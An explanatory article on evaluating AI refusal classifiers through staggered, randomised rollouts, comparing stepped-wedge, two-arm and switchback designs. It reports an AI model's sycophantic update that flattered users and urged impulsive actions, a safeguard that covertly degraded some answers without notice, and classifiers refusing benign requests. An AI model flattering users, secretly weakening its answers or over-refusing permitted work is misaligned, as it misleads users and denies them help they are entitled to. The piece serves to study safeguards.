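# Measuring the effect of AI safety mitigations with staggered, irreversible rollouts

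## What a staggered rollout is and what it can measure

In a staggered rollout, users receive a change at different times and then keep it. Software firms release features this way, and health services have introduced vaccines this way. A company that runs an AI product can do the same with a safeguard. If the company assigns start dates at random, the rollout is also an experiment, because the users still waiting show what would have happened without the safeguard.

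A *mitigation* is a change to a deployed AI product meant to reduce harm. A common example is a refusal classifier, a separate model that reads a conversation and blocks or reroutes requests it judges dangerous. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has refusal classifiers for biology, which send blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the company expected many false positives at launch and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that another new classifier for the same model flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company that switches on a refusal classifier therefore needs to find out how many harmful answers it prevents and how many *benign refusals* it causes, meaning harmless requests blocked or rerouted by mistake.

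Suppose the company switches the classifier on for everybody on 1 March, and harmful answers fall by half over the next two weeks. The classifier may have caused the fall, but the company may also have updated the underlying model that week, people may have stopped using a popular jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets round a model's safeguards), or the students may have gone on holiday. Once every user has the classifier, the company cannot use the data to tell these explanations apart.

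### Forty-two groups over fourteen weeks

A hypothetical company has a refusal classifier ready to ship. It sorts its accounts into 42 groups, each producing 100,000 conversations per two-week period. Without the classifier, about 60 of those 100,000 end in a harmful completion, an answer that gives someone dangerous help. The company expects the classifier to reduce that to 30. The launch runs for seven periods. No group has the classifier in period 1, and seven more groups, drawn at random, receive it at the start of each later period.

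A *unit* is anything with its own start date, such as a user, an account, an organisation or a region. A *cluster* is a group of users who all receive the mitigation at the same time. In this launch the clusters are the units, so the company has 42 units to compare, however many millions of users they contain. A *wave* is the set of units that start in the same period, and this launch has six waves of seven clusters. Statisticians call a staggered rollout a *stepped-wedge design* when the start dates are random and every unit has the mitigation by the end. The name describes the staircase pattern in the grid, where 1 marks a period with the classifier and 0 a period without it.

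| Wave (7 clusters each) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts in period 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts in period 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts in period 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts in period 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts in period 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
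| Clusters with / without | 0 / 42 | 7 / 35 | 14 / 28 | 21 / 21 | 28 / 14 | 35 / 7 | 42 / 0 |

Once the company turns the classifier on, it leaves it on. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (Xiong, Athey and colleagues, 2019) studies launches of this kind because practical constraints often stop units from switching back, and because a unit that does switch back may not return to its original state. For example, a user who has learned to phrase requests to get past a classifier still knows how after the company removes it.

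The grid has two measures of time. *Calendar time* is the time since the study began, which is the same for all clusters. *Exposure time* is the time since a given cluster received the classifier. In period 5, clusters that started in period 3 have an exposure time of two periods, and clusters that have just started have one of zero.

Comparing clusters within a column of the grid holds calendar time fixed, and most of the information comes from these comparisons. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads online in period 5 and adds 20 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations everywhere, with or without the classifier. A shock that hits all units equally in one calendar period is called a *period effect*. The clusters that start in period 5 go from 60 harmful completions in period 4 to 50 in period 5, so a before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 10 for the classifier. The 14 clusters still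 waiting go from 60 to 80. Within period 5 the rates are therefore 50 with the classifier and 80 without it, and the difference of 30 is the classifier's actual effect.

A row compares a cluster with its own past. That removes lasting differences between clusters (one may be full of security researchers, another of accountants) but leaves every period effect in. Rows are still useful, as a correction to the columns. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show how with a case of two periods, in which some units start in the second and the rest wait:

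estimate = (treated mean − waiting mean, after the start) − β × (treated mean − waiting mean, before the start)

With random start dates, the second bracket is zero on average, so any fixed β gives the right answer on average. Setting β to 0 gives the plain difference within the period, and setting it to 1 gives what economists call difference-in-differences. The choice of β affects how precise the estimate is. The better a cluster's past predicts its future, the more weight the earlier gap should get.

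The grid also limits the company to measuring the classifier's effect over its first ten weeks of use. By period 7 every cluster has the classifier, so there is no group without it for comparison. In period 6 the clusters that have had it longest are those that started in period 2, and only seven clusters are still waiting to receive it. If attackers need six months to find a way around the classifier, this design will not detect the change.

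### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect using *potential outcomes*, the results that would have followed from each possible choice. Here, Y(i,t,g) is the outcome that cluster i would have in period t if it started in period g, with g = ∞ if it never starts. In every period, each cluster has one potential outcome for each possible start period, but the company sees only the one for the start period the cluster drew.

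Say cluster 12 starts in period 3, and in period 4 it has 31 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations. That is Y(12,4,3). The effect on this cluster in this period is Y(12,4,3) − Y(12,4,∞), and the second term, which might be 58, is something nobody will ever observe. What the company can estimate is an average over all clusters, which Roth and Sant'Anna write as

ATE(t,g) = average over i of [Y(i,t,g) − Y(i,t,∞)]

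Because the company drew the dates at random, the seven clusters that started in period 3 are a random sample of all 42, and so are the 21 clusters still waiting in period 4. The difference between the two groups' mean rates in period 4 estimates ATE(4,3). The grid yields fifteen such estimates, one for each combination of start period and calendar period that still has clusters waiting. An analyst can group them by exposure time to see whether the effect fades or grows with use, or by calendar time to see whether the classifier did worse in the fortnight of the new jailbreak. The analyst can also average all fifteen, but the result depends on the weight given to each.

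### What has to be true

The reasoning so far depends on several assumptions. In *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, Athey and Imbens (2018) separate the one an experimenter can guarantee from those that are claims about how the world behaves.

The company can guarantee only one condition, *random start dates*, which means that every way of assigning 42 clusters to six waves of seven (there are roughly 9 × 10^28) must be equally likely. A lottery meets this condition, provided that nobody changes the result afterward, for example when a product manager moves a nervous customer into the last wave.

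*No anticipation* means that a cluster's outcome before its start date does not depend on when that date is. In symbols, Y(i,t,g) = Y(i,t,∞) whenever t is earlier than g. This lets a cluster that will start next month stand in for one that never starts. The assumption would fail if the company announced the schedule and people with bad intentions hurried to get their answers before the classifier reached them. The rate in the waiting clusters would rise, and the classifier would look better than it is. Roth and Sant'Anna note that if people can react only within a known number of periods before the start, the analyst can count the treatment as beginning that much earlier.

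*No spillover* means that one cluster's start date does not affect another cluster's outcomes. In *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reanalyse a trial in which 11 hospitals switched one at a time to ordering palliative care by default. They find no spillover plausible there because the hospitals did not interact. It is less plausible for accounts on an AI product, because a user whom the classifier blocks may open another account in a cluster that does not have the classifier yet.

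*One version of the treatment* means that every wave gets the same thing. If engineers loosen the classifier's threshold in period 4, an average over the whole launch combines the effects of two versions. Zhang and colleagues add a much stronger condition, that the length of exposure makes no difference to outcomes. In their hospitals, this would fail if the palliative care teams became more skilled with practice or burned out. Athey and Imbens call the condition invariance to history and find it more plausible when each period has different people. An AI product has mostly the same users from one period to the next, and some of them get better at evading refusals, so the condition probably does not hold for a refusal classifier. The comparisons within a period do not need it, and the notation Y(i,t,g) lets the effect depend on both calendar time and exposure time.

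The remaining assumption concerns *how outcomes differ between clusters and periods*. A simple form of the model in Xiong and colleagues is

outcome = cluster level + period effect + treatment effect (if the classifier is on) + noise

The model allows some clusters to have consistently higher outcomes, and some periods to have higher outcomes in every cluster, but it assumes no other systematic variation. A jailbreak that spreads only among Portuguese speakers violates this assumption if those users are concentrated in some clusters. Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator is right on average even then, as long as rollout dates are random and there is no anticipation or spillover. An analysis that uses before-and-after comparisons without that guarantee relies on the assumption, which may fail in a product that changes from month to month.

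### Vaccination teams and feature ramps

The design got its name from a randomised vaccine trial that began in The Gambia in 1986. The trial added the hepatitis B vaccine to routine infant immunisations, mainly to prevent liver cancer in adult life. *20-Years of Population-Based Cancer Registration in Hepatitis B and Liver Cancer Prevention* (Bah, Carrieri and colleagues, 2013) describes how the country set up a national registry the same year to count the cancers. The vaccination teams adopted the vaccine in random order, in 17 steps 10 to 12 weeks apart. By 1990 the trial had two cohorts of about 60,000 children each, one with the new vaccine and one without. *Preventing primary liver cancer* (Montesano, 2011) reports that at nine years of age the vaccine gave 84% protection against infection and 94% against chronic carriage of the virus. Results on liver cancer were not due until 2017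 or later.

The Gambian trial could continue its comparison for decades after the rollout ended because children who missed the vaccine in infancy stayed in the comparison cohort. In the AI launch, the comparison ends when the last waiting cluster gets the classifier in period 7.

Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, took the term from the Gambian study and searched for others like it. They found only 12, most of them published since 2002, and no two used the same method of analysis. They also describe a missed chance to use the design in Sure Start, a British programme for deprived areas that had a £20 million evaluation. The responsible ministry ruled out any trial that would leave some areas without help, but the programme then reached its areas in six waves between 1999 and 2003. If the ministry had randomised the order, it could have run an experiment without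 excluding any area.

Technology firms adopted staggered launches separately. They commonly release a feature to a small share of users, watch for faults, and then raise the share, a practice they call ramping. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes the ramp of a new version of a customer-service assistant. At the 5% stage, 1,346 randomly chosen users had the new version and 1,328 had the old. The new version handed a user to a human agent on request in 3.08% of responses, compared with 5.60% for the old. The share of users who solved their problem unaided was 5.1 points higher with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, and the gain was smaller at a later stage, when more users had the new version. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a similar test at Alibaba in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 of 647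 customer-service workers had an AI agent to supervise and the rest did not. The company gave the agent to everyone the day after the test ended.

Both are sound experiments on AI products, and they show that firms have the systems to randomise. But each reports a single comparison between two groups, and each tests a feature meant to improve service rather than a mitigation meant to prevent harm.

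### What developers publish now

No AI developer appears to have published an account of launching a safety mitigation in several waves with random start dates. Developers mostly publish a rate for the new system alongside a rate for the old one.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example, because the company has released more detail than most. Anthropic trains these refusal classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what a model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest version, Constitutional Classifiers++, refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rate the company puts at 87% below that of the original system.

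The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes the same number slightly differently, as the share of all queries that the system flagged between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which ordinarily means that a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. Some of the flagged queries were presumably dangerous, so 0.05% is closer to an upper bound on the rate of benign refusals than an estimate of it. That bound is low, but it is still 50 in every 100,000 queries, and the hypothetical company hopes to prevent 30 harmful completions in every 100,000 conversations. At these rates, a classifier can refuse as many benign queries as it prevents harmful completions, so the company has to count both when it launches one.

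The 87% reduction is harder to interpret. It compares the new figure with 0.38% from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an increase of about 19 refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That earlier system guarded an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and its rules covered only chemical weapons. The classifier, the model and the traffic all changed between the two measurements, and the unit counted changed from conversations to queries. Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own last-generation system, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. Two intermediate designs in the same comparison had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

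These problems don't make the 0.05% flag rate wrong, since anyone with the logs can calculate it without a comparison group. But a comparison group is needed to go from "the new system flags less" to "the new classifier caused refusals to fall by 87%". Effects on harm are even harder to establish. Anthropic's evidence on harm comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break the system on purpose. About 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, turned up one high-risk vulnerability. That is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't measure how many harmful completions the system prevents in ordinary use. That number depends on how many people try and on what they do after a refusal, which can't be observed in shadow mode because the classifier doesn't refuse anyone.

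OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the same gap. The company estimates that, in conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance, an update made ChatGPT fall short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI had widened access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It describes no group of users who kept the August version over the same weeks. The improvement may well be real, and clinicians also preferred the new model's answers to those of the older GPT-4o. But it is impossible to tell from the production figures how much of the fall came from the model, the rerouting, or a change in who was writing to ChatGPT that autumn.

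## Deciding whether to stagger the launch

To measure a classifier's effect, a company has to leave some users without it for a while. It can do this by staggering the rollout, holding back a random group for months, or turning the classifier on and off. It could also do without a comparison group, turn the classifier on for everyone at once, and compare the rates before and after. People often dismiss on-and-off testing because, they say, a company cannot withdraw a safeguard once it has launched. This can mean four different things, and only some of them limit what the company can do.

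### Four meanings of "irreversible"

The company may already be committed to a safeguard. For example, it may have told customers that a classifier is permanent, or a law may require an age check in one country. The company has to plan around a legal duty, but it chooses what to promise customers. If it wants to keep its options open, it can promise the safeguard from a later date.

Removing the classifier may expose people to a known danger. Even if the facts show that harmful completions would rise from 30 back to 60 per 100,000 conversations, someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable for a fortnight. The same concern makes a staggered launch harder to defend. If the company knows that removing the classifier would hurt people, it also knows that withholding it hurts them, and it will struggle to justify making one wave wait until period 7.

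Users and attackers may have learned from the safeguard, and they keep that knowledge after the company switches the safeguard off.

Finally, removing a mitigation may be technically difficult. A refusal classifier is a separate model, so an engineer can usually bypass it by changing a setting. A mitigation trained into the main model is harder to remove, because the company must retrain the model or keep serving the old one. This difficulty is real when the time comes to remove the mitigation, but it results from earlier engineering choices. De Hoop, van der Tweel and colleagues (2015) warn in *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines*, a comparison of trial designs, that undoing a failed treatment costs more after a stepped-wedge trial, because every cluster has paid to adopt it. They expected little such cost for one of their own examples, a score that sorts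 emergency patients with chest pain by risk, and a refusal classifier is similar in this respect.

A promise, a danger or a high cost can stop a company from running an on-and-off test. Even when the company is free to run one, learning makes the results misleading.

### A safeguard that changed within days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the description of the safeguard from the system card published with the model. The safeguard would make the model less effective on requests about topics such as pretraining pipelines or chip design, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and users would not be notified. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,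 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the immediate outcry over the secrecy. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the details. Flagged requests would now go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see this each time. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so it would have taken time to make it robust enough. It added that a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives.

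Anthropic had thus changed a live safeguard within days, which shows that neither engineering nor any promise prevented it from doing so. But it still kept a safeguard in place, and it could not make people forget what they had learned. Developers of rival models now knew that the restriction existed and could see when a request triggered it. If Anthropic hid the safeguard again, its users would know more than they had on launch day.

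The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that a company should not make its measurement plan depend on hiding safeguards from users. Hiding them would help the experiment, since users adapt less to something they do not notice.

### What each launch costs in waiting

If the company's forecast is right, each period that a cluster waits for the classifier adds 30 harmful completions. The table counts waiting from period 2, when the classifier is ready. Even if all 42 clusters had the classifier throughout periods 2 to 7, they would produce 7,560 harmful completions.

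| Launch | Cluster-periods of waiting | Extra harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts in period 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half start, the rest follow after two periods | 42 | 1,260 |
| Half start, the rest follow after six periods | 126 | 3,780 |
| Staggered over six waves | 105 | 3,150 |
| On for half the clusters at a time, for six periods | 126 | 3,780 |
| Four clusters wait for a year, everyone else starts | 104 | 3,120 |

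Waiting also spares people benign refusals, so these figures are the cost of delay only if the classifier is worth having.

In a **before-and-after** design, the company turns the mitigation on for everyone at once. This avoids delay, but the company must then assume that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same or followed a known trend. Watson, Girling and Hemming (2022), in *Optimal Study Designs for Cluster Randomised Trials*, exclude before-and-after studies from the designs they compare because such studies contain no randomised comparison.

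Unlike most health programmes, a classifier can start everywhere at a known minute, which makes it easier to judge its effect by comparing harm before and after launch. Without the classifier, the 42 clusters together produce about 180 harmful completions a day. If that number has been steady for a year and drops to 90 on launch day, any other explanation has to account for a drop on that day. The before-and-after comparison is much weaker for slow effects, such as users gradually learning to evade the classifier, and for effects no bigger than the usual swings from week to week. Launching everywhere at once is the better choice when no delay is acceptable.

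In a two-arm test, the company draws 21 clusters at random to start in period 2 and holds back the other 21. As in a staggered launch, the comparison depends on random assignment and on clusters not affecting each other. Changes over time are less of a problem in a two-arm test, because both arms go through the same weeks. In the staggered launch, the average conversation without the classifier takes place in period 2.7 and the average conversation with it in period 5.3. An analyst who pools these conversations without adjusting for time will attribute to the classifier the effects of anything else that changed between those periods.

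Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, treat this as a central weakness of the stepped-wedge design, though they think the risk is low in studies with many clusters. They conclude that a two-arm trial is probably preferable wherever it is feasible.

The two-arm test also gives a balanced comparison sooner. In the first two weeks, the company should expect about 630 harmful completions in the protected half and 1,260 in the waiting half. That gap is too large to be explained by chance variation in the counts, although large differences between clusters could still obscure it. In the same two weeks, the staggered launch has only seven clusters with the classifier and 35 without.

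If the company stops the test after two periods and protects everybody, it causes far less waiting than the staggered launch would. This advantage shrinks as the test goes on. After five periods, the 21 held-back clusters have waited a total of 105 cluster-periods, the same total as in the staggered launch.

A small lasting holdout can detect slow changes that a staggered launch misses, such as attackers finding a way round the classifier after six months. Keeping four of the 42 clusters without the classifier for a year involves about as much total waiting as staggering the whole launch, but those four clusters do all of the waiting, and a comparison based on so few is weak. Watson and colleagues also describe hybrid designs, which combine staggered clusters with others that stay in one condition throughout. A company could stagger most of its launch and keep a few clusters without the classifier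 after period 7.

In a **switchback**, each cluster has the classifier in some periods and not in others, in an order the company draws at random. Each cluster serves as its own comparison, and Watson and colleagues report that such crossover designs are almost always statistically optimal if a study can remove the treatment as well as add it. The company can remove the classifier, but people will keep what they have learned from it, which can bias the result in either direction.

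Suppose people blocked by the classifier ask again two weeks later, when it is off. The rate is 30 per 100,000 in "on" periods and 90 in "off" periods, the usual 60 plus the 30 postponed requests. The company measures an effect of 60, even though the classifier prevented nothing over the whole test. A permanent classifier that lowered the rate from 60 to 30 would have half that effect.

Suppose instead that the blocked users conclude that the product no longer helps with such requests, and some of them stay away. The "off" rate falls to 45, and the company measures an effect of 15, half the true effect.

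In both cases, an "off" period that follows an "on" period does not show Y(i,t,∞), the outcome in a cluster that never had the classifier. Medical researchers can often deal with a drug's carry-over effects by waiting until the body has cleared it, but a user may remember for years how to get past a filter.

*Designing a stepped wedge trial* (Copas, Lewis et al., 2015) separates trials in which many people experience both conditions from trials in which each person experiences only one. An AI product with regular users is the first type, for which *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas et al., 2015) warns about carry-over. A staggered launch handles carry-over better than a switchback because each cluster moves in only one direction. What users learn after the classifier arrives is part of its effect, and users in the waiting clusters have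 not yet had the chance to learn it, unless word spreads between clusters. A switchback is better for changes that users barely notice and that put nobody at risk, such as a version of the classifier that does the same job with less computing power.

### The dispute over delaying protection

Brown and Lilford recommended the stepped wedge for treatments that researchers expect to do more good than harm, because a two-arm trial would deny the treatment to some participants. They also recommended it when it is impossible to deliver the treatment everywhere at once. *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* (Beard, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 trials from 2010 to 2014. In 21, the researchers cited practical obstacles to a simultaneous start. In 16, they said that the evidence already favoured the treatment and that denying it to some groups would be unethical.

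Kotz, Spigt and colleagues (2012), in *Use of the stepped wedge design cannot be recommended*, rejected the ethical argument. According to Beard and colleagues, they argued that a two-arm trial can also treat everyone eventually, by putting its control group on a waiting list or by treating that group once the results are good. Other critics added that stepped-wedge trials often take longer and that they give every cluster the treatment before anyone knows whether it works.

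Defenders of the stepped-wedge design answered with practical arguments. In *Stepped wedge cluster randomized trials are efficient*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2013) argued that some interventions would otherwise go unevaluated. In *The stepped wedge design does not inherently have more power*, Kotz, Spigt and colleagues (2013) disputed the statistical part of the defence. Beard and colleagues also report that Mdege and colleagues, who had reviewed earlier stepped-wedge trials, accepted many of the objections but held that for a new policy the alternative is often no randomised trial at all.

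Most of the ethical dispute is about *equipoise*, which means genuine uncertainty or disagreement among experts about which option is better. Hemming and Taljaard argue that if a treatment is known to work, a duty to give it to every cluster is equally a duty to give it to every individual without delay. A stepped wedge delays it for some individuals. In the 42-group launch, exactly half of all conversations over the seven periods take place without the classifier.

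In *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015) also find no argument that justifies delaying a treatment that it would be wrong to withhold. They accept, though, that researchers can expect a treatment to work and still be in equipoise, because the researchers may not know how well it will work in a particular setting or whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

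### A classifier that could protect everyone in an hour

Limited capacity is a strong reason to stagger the rollouts in the trials that Prost and colleagues studied. In Burkina Faso, for instance, a community health insurance scheme could not have started in all 33 areas at once. Limited capacity is a weak reason to stagger a classifier that an engineer can switch on for every account in an hour. A company may still lack the computing power to screen all traffic, or the staff to handle complaints about refusals of benign requests. It may also want to test for software faults on a small share of traffic first, but that justifies a delay of hours or days, not twelve weeks.

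Hargreaves and colleagues accept a stepped wedge without equipoise (real uncertainty about whether the intervention helps) when a launch is meant to deliver the benefit and phasing is inevitable. For this classifier, phasing is a choice, so the company needs equipoise.

Whether the company has equipoise depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose the classifier causes 50 benign refusals per 100,000 conversations and, if it works, prevents 30 harmful completions. If the company considers one harmful completion as bad as 100 benign refusals, preventing 30 is worth 3,000 benign refusals. Even if the company gave the classifier only a one-in-fifty chance of working, the expected benefit would be worth 60 benign refusals, more than the 50 it causes. The company could not credibly claim equipoise, and it should switch the classifier on for everybody.

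The benefits and harms are much closer to equal for a strict classifier that blocks 2,500 harmless requests to prevent the same 30 harmful completions. A modest error in either estimate could reverse the conclusion, so a randomised launch is a reasonable way to settle the question. The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 100, which the company should choose before it sees any results.

People in the medical debate also assume that those who wait are the ones at risk. This is true for a safeguard that responds to signs of self-harm. With a classifier that blocks help with weapons, the potential victims are mostly not the account holders, and they gain nothing from a fair lottery among accounts. Their risk depends on the total number of unprotected conversations. A two-arm test that ends after two periods allows fewer of these than the staggered launch, and turning the classifier on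 for everyone at once allows the fewest.

The political argument for staggering is stronger. Prost and colleagues write that when an organisation has already decided to launch, randomising the order gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. They call this a powerful argument, yet they found it in only one of 31 trials. It fits AI companies well, since they often decide on a safeguard first and look at its effects afterwards. But Hemming and Taljaard reply that managers who agree to randomise the order of a launch might also agree to a two-arm test with a waiting list. This seems quite likely at an AI company, because four weeks with half the accounts waiting is probably easier to approve than a twelve-week staggered schedule.

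The delay from a staggered launch also has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If cautious managers would have kept the classifier in internal testing until period 5 and then launched it everywhere, all 42 clusters would have waited three periods, a total of 126 cluster-periods. A staggered launch that begins in period 2 leaves fewer people waiting.

The waiting must also serve a purpose. De Hoop and colleagues argue that evidence has no social value if it cannot change a decision. If a company has promised to keep its classifier whatever the results, it should therefore know in advance what else it will use them to decide, such as how strict the classifier should be.

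A company that cannot justify delaying a safeguard may still be able to stagger a later change to it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. When a company loosens a classifier in waves, the clusters that wait keep the stricter version, so they get more benign refusals for a few weeks but don't have to wait for protection. Comparing them with the clusters that have already switched shows how much more harm the stricter version prevents.

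### Choosing a launch

| Situation | Launch | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse could be catastrophic, or a jailbreak is spreading fast | Everyone at once, with a before-and-after comparison; stagger any later loosening | Delay costs more than the evidence is worth |
| Experts doubt that the benefit outweighs the benign refusals, and a few weeks of data would settle it | Two-arm test, then everyone | It leaves fewer people waiting if it ends within five periods |
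| Capacity is limited, or managers reject a two-arm test but accept a random order | Staggered launch | It provides a randomised comparison that the company would otherwise lack |
| The harm is mild, and the effect may fade over many months | Small lasting holdout, possibly after a staggered launch | A comparison group remains after everyone else has started |
| Users barely notice the change, and removing it endangers nobody | Switchback | Each cluster is its own comparison, with little carry-over |
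| A law requires the safeguard from one date in a whole country | Everyone there at once, compared with countries outside the law | The company may not hold anyone back |

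## Choosing the outcome and measuring it the same way in every group

Random start dates give the company comparable groups of accounts with and without the classifier. The company still has to decide what to count, how long after the start to count it, and who or what does the counting. Mistakes in these decisions can double the estimated effect or reverse its sign, and a larger launch doesn't correct them.

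### Harm, refusals, lost users and the world outside

The obvious safety outcome for a refusal classifier is the number of harmful completions per 100,000 conversations. It shows any effect within days, and the company can measure it in every cluster. But it counts a recipe for a nerve agent the same as much milder dangerous help, so the company should also count the gravest cases separately, even if there are too few to compare. The rate also misses users who split a dangerous request across several conversations that each look harmless, so if the classifier leads people to do this, the recorded rate will fall even though the harm continues.

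A company can always improve a safety outcome by blocking more requests, and a classifier that refuses every request reduces harmful completions to zero. The company therefore also needs to measure how the classifier affects legitimate use. Refusals of harmless requests are the natural measure, because a stricter threshold usually increases them as it reduces harm. The main model refuses some harmless requests even without the classifier, so the company should count all refusals of harmless requests in both groups and attribute only the difference between the groups to the classifier.

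A count of refused benign requests does not measure how much each refusal disrupts the user's work. A student might rephrase the question and get an answer ten seconds later, while a vaccine researcher might lose an afternoon. The count also leaves out questions people stop asking because they expect a refusal. The number of users who leave the product captures some of this, but people may take months to leave, and the number also includes would-be attackers who gave up because the classifier worked.

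Harm outside the product, such as poisonings or fraud, matters most, but the company can rarely measure it. The worst harms are too rare to compare across 42 groups, and investigators can seldom trace one to an account. A user whom the classifier blocks may also get the same answer from another company's model, so the product's rate of harmful completions can fall without making anyone safer. Researchers in the Gambian vaccine trial also had to measure infections long before they could count cancers, but they knew that the infection causes the cancer. The link between harmful completions and harm in the world is much less certain, so a fall from 60 to 30 is direct evidence about the product but only indirect evidence about public safety.

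### Why user ratings are a poor test of a safeguard

Product teams already collect user ratings, which makes them a convenient measure of a mitigation's downsides, but users tend to rate refusals poorly, especially those on ethical grounds. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons (many others were ties). Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%.

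These results come from older models and from volunteers who judged a single exchange, but they show that people marked down justified refusals almost as heavily as doubtful ones. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, so many of those refusals were probably unnecessary. But refusals won only 11% of the time even when the tool had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% when it had not. So an average satisfaction score would fall even if the classifier never made a mistake. Ratings are more useful if the company looks only at users whose requests were harmless.

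Newer results are similar. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each saw 18 answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were true, some were deliberately false, and for most participants a few were refusals. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

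The refusals in that experiment expressed uncertainty, not safety concerns, and were far more frequent than a typical user of the hypothetical product would see. But the wording does affect how people react to a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zheng and colleagues, that people view a flat refusal more negatively than a reply that gives safe general information without harmful details. The company should therefore keep the refusal message, like the classifier, the same for every wave.

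OpenAI learned in April 2025 how far ratings can mislead. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

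Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model live with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

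A bigger test or a longer rollout with the same measures would probably have produced the same result, because users did like the model and nobody was measuring the harm. The update had also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the test partly scored the model on something OpenAI had trained it to increase. A grader reading a sample of conversations for flattery and bad advice could have caught the problem in the first days. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when live tests look good.

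### An effect that changes with time

Even with a good outcome, "the effect of the classifier" can mean several things, because the effect can change over time. Suppose the classifier prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations in a cluster's first fortnight, then 27, 24, 21 and 18 in the next four as users learn to get round it. Let δ(s) be the effect at exposure time s, counted in two-week periods, so that δ(0) = 30 and δ(4) = 18. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, call this series the effect curve and define several ways to summarise it.

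| Quantity | Definition | In this example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at each exposure time | δ(0), δ(1), and so on | 30, 27, 24, 21, 18 | When to retrain the classifier |
| Time-averaged effect | Mean of δ(s) over a stated interval | 24 over ten weeks | Whether the benefit so far justifies the benign refusals |
| Long-term effect | The level at which the curve settles | Unknown, because the curve is still falling | Whether to keep the classifier for good |
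| Total effect | Rate if nobody has the classifier, minus rate if everybody has it | Equal to the others only without spillover | Whether to give it to everybody |

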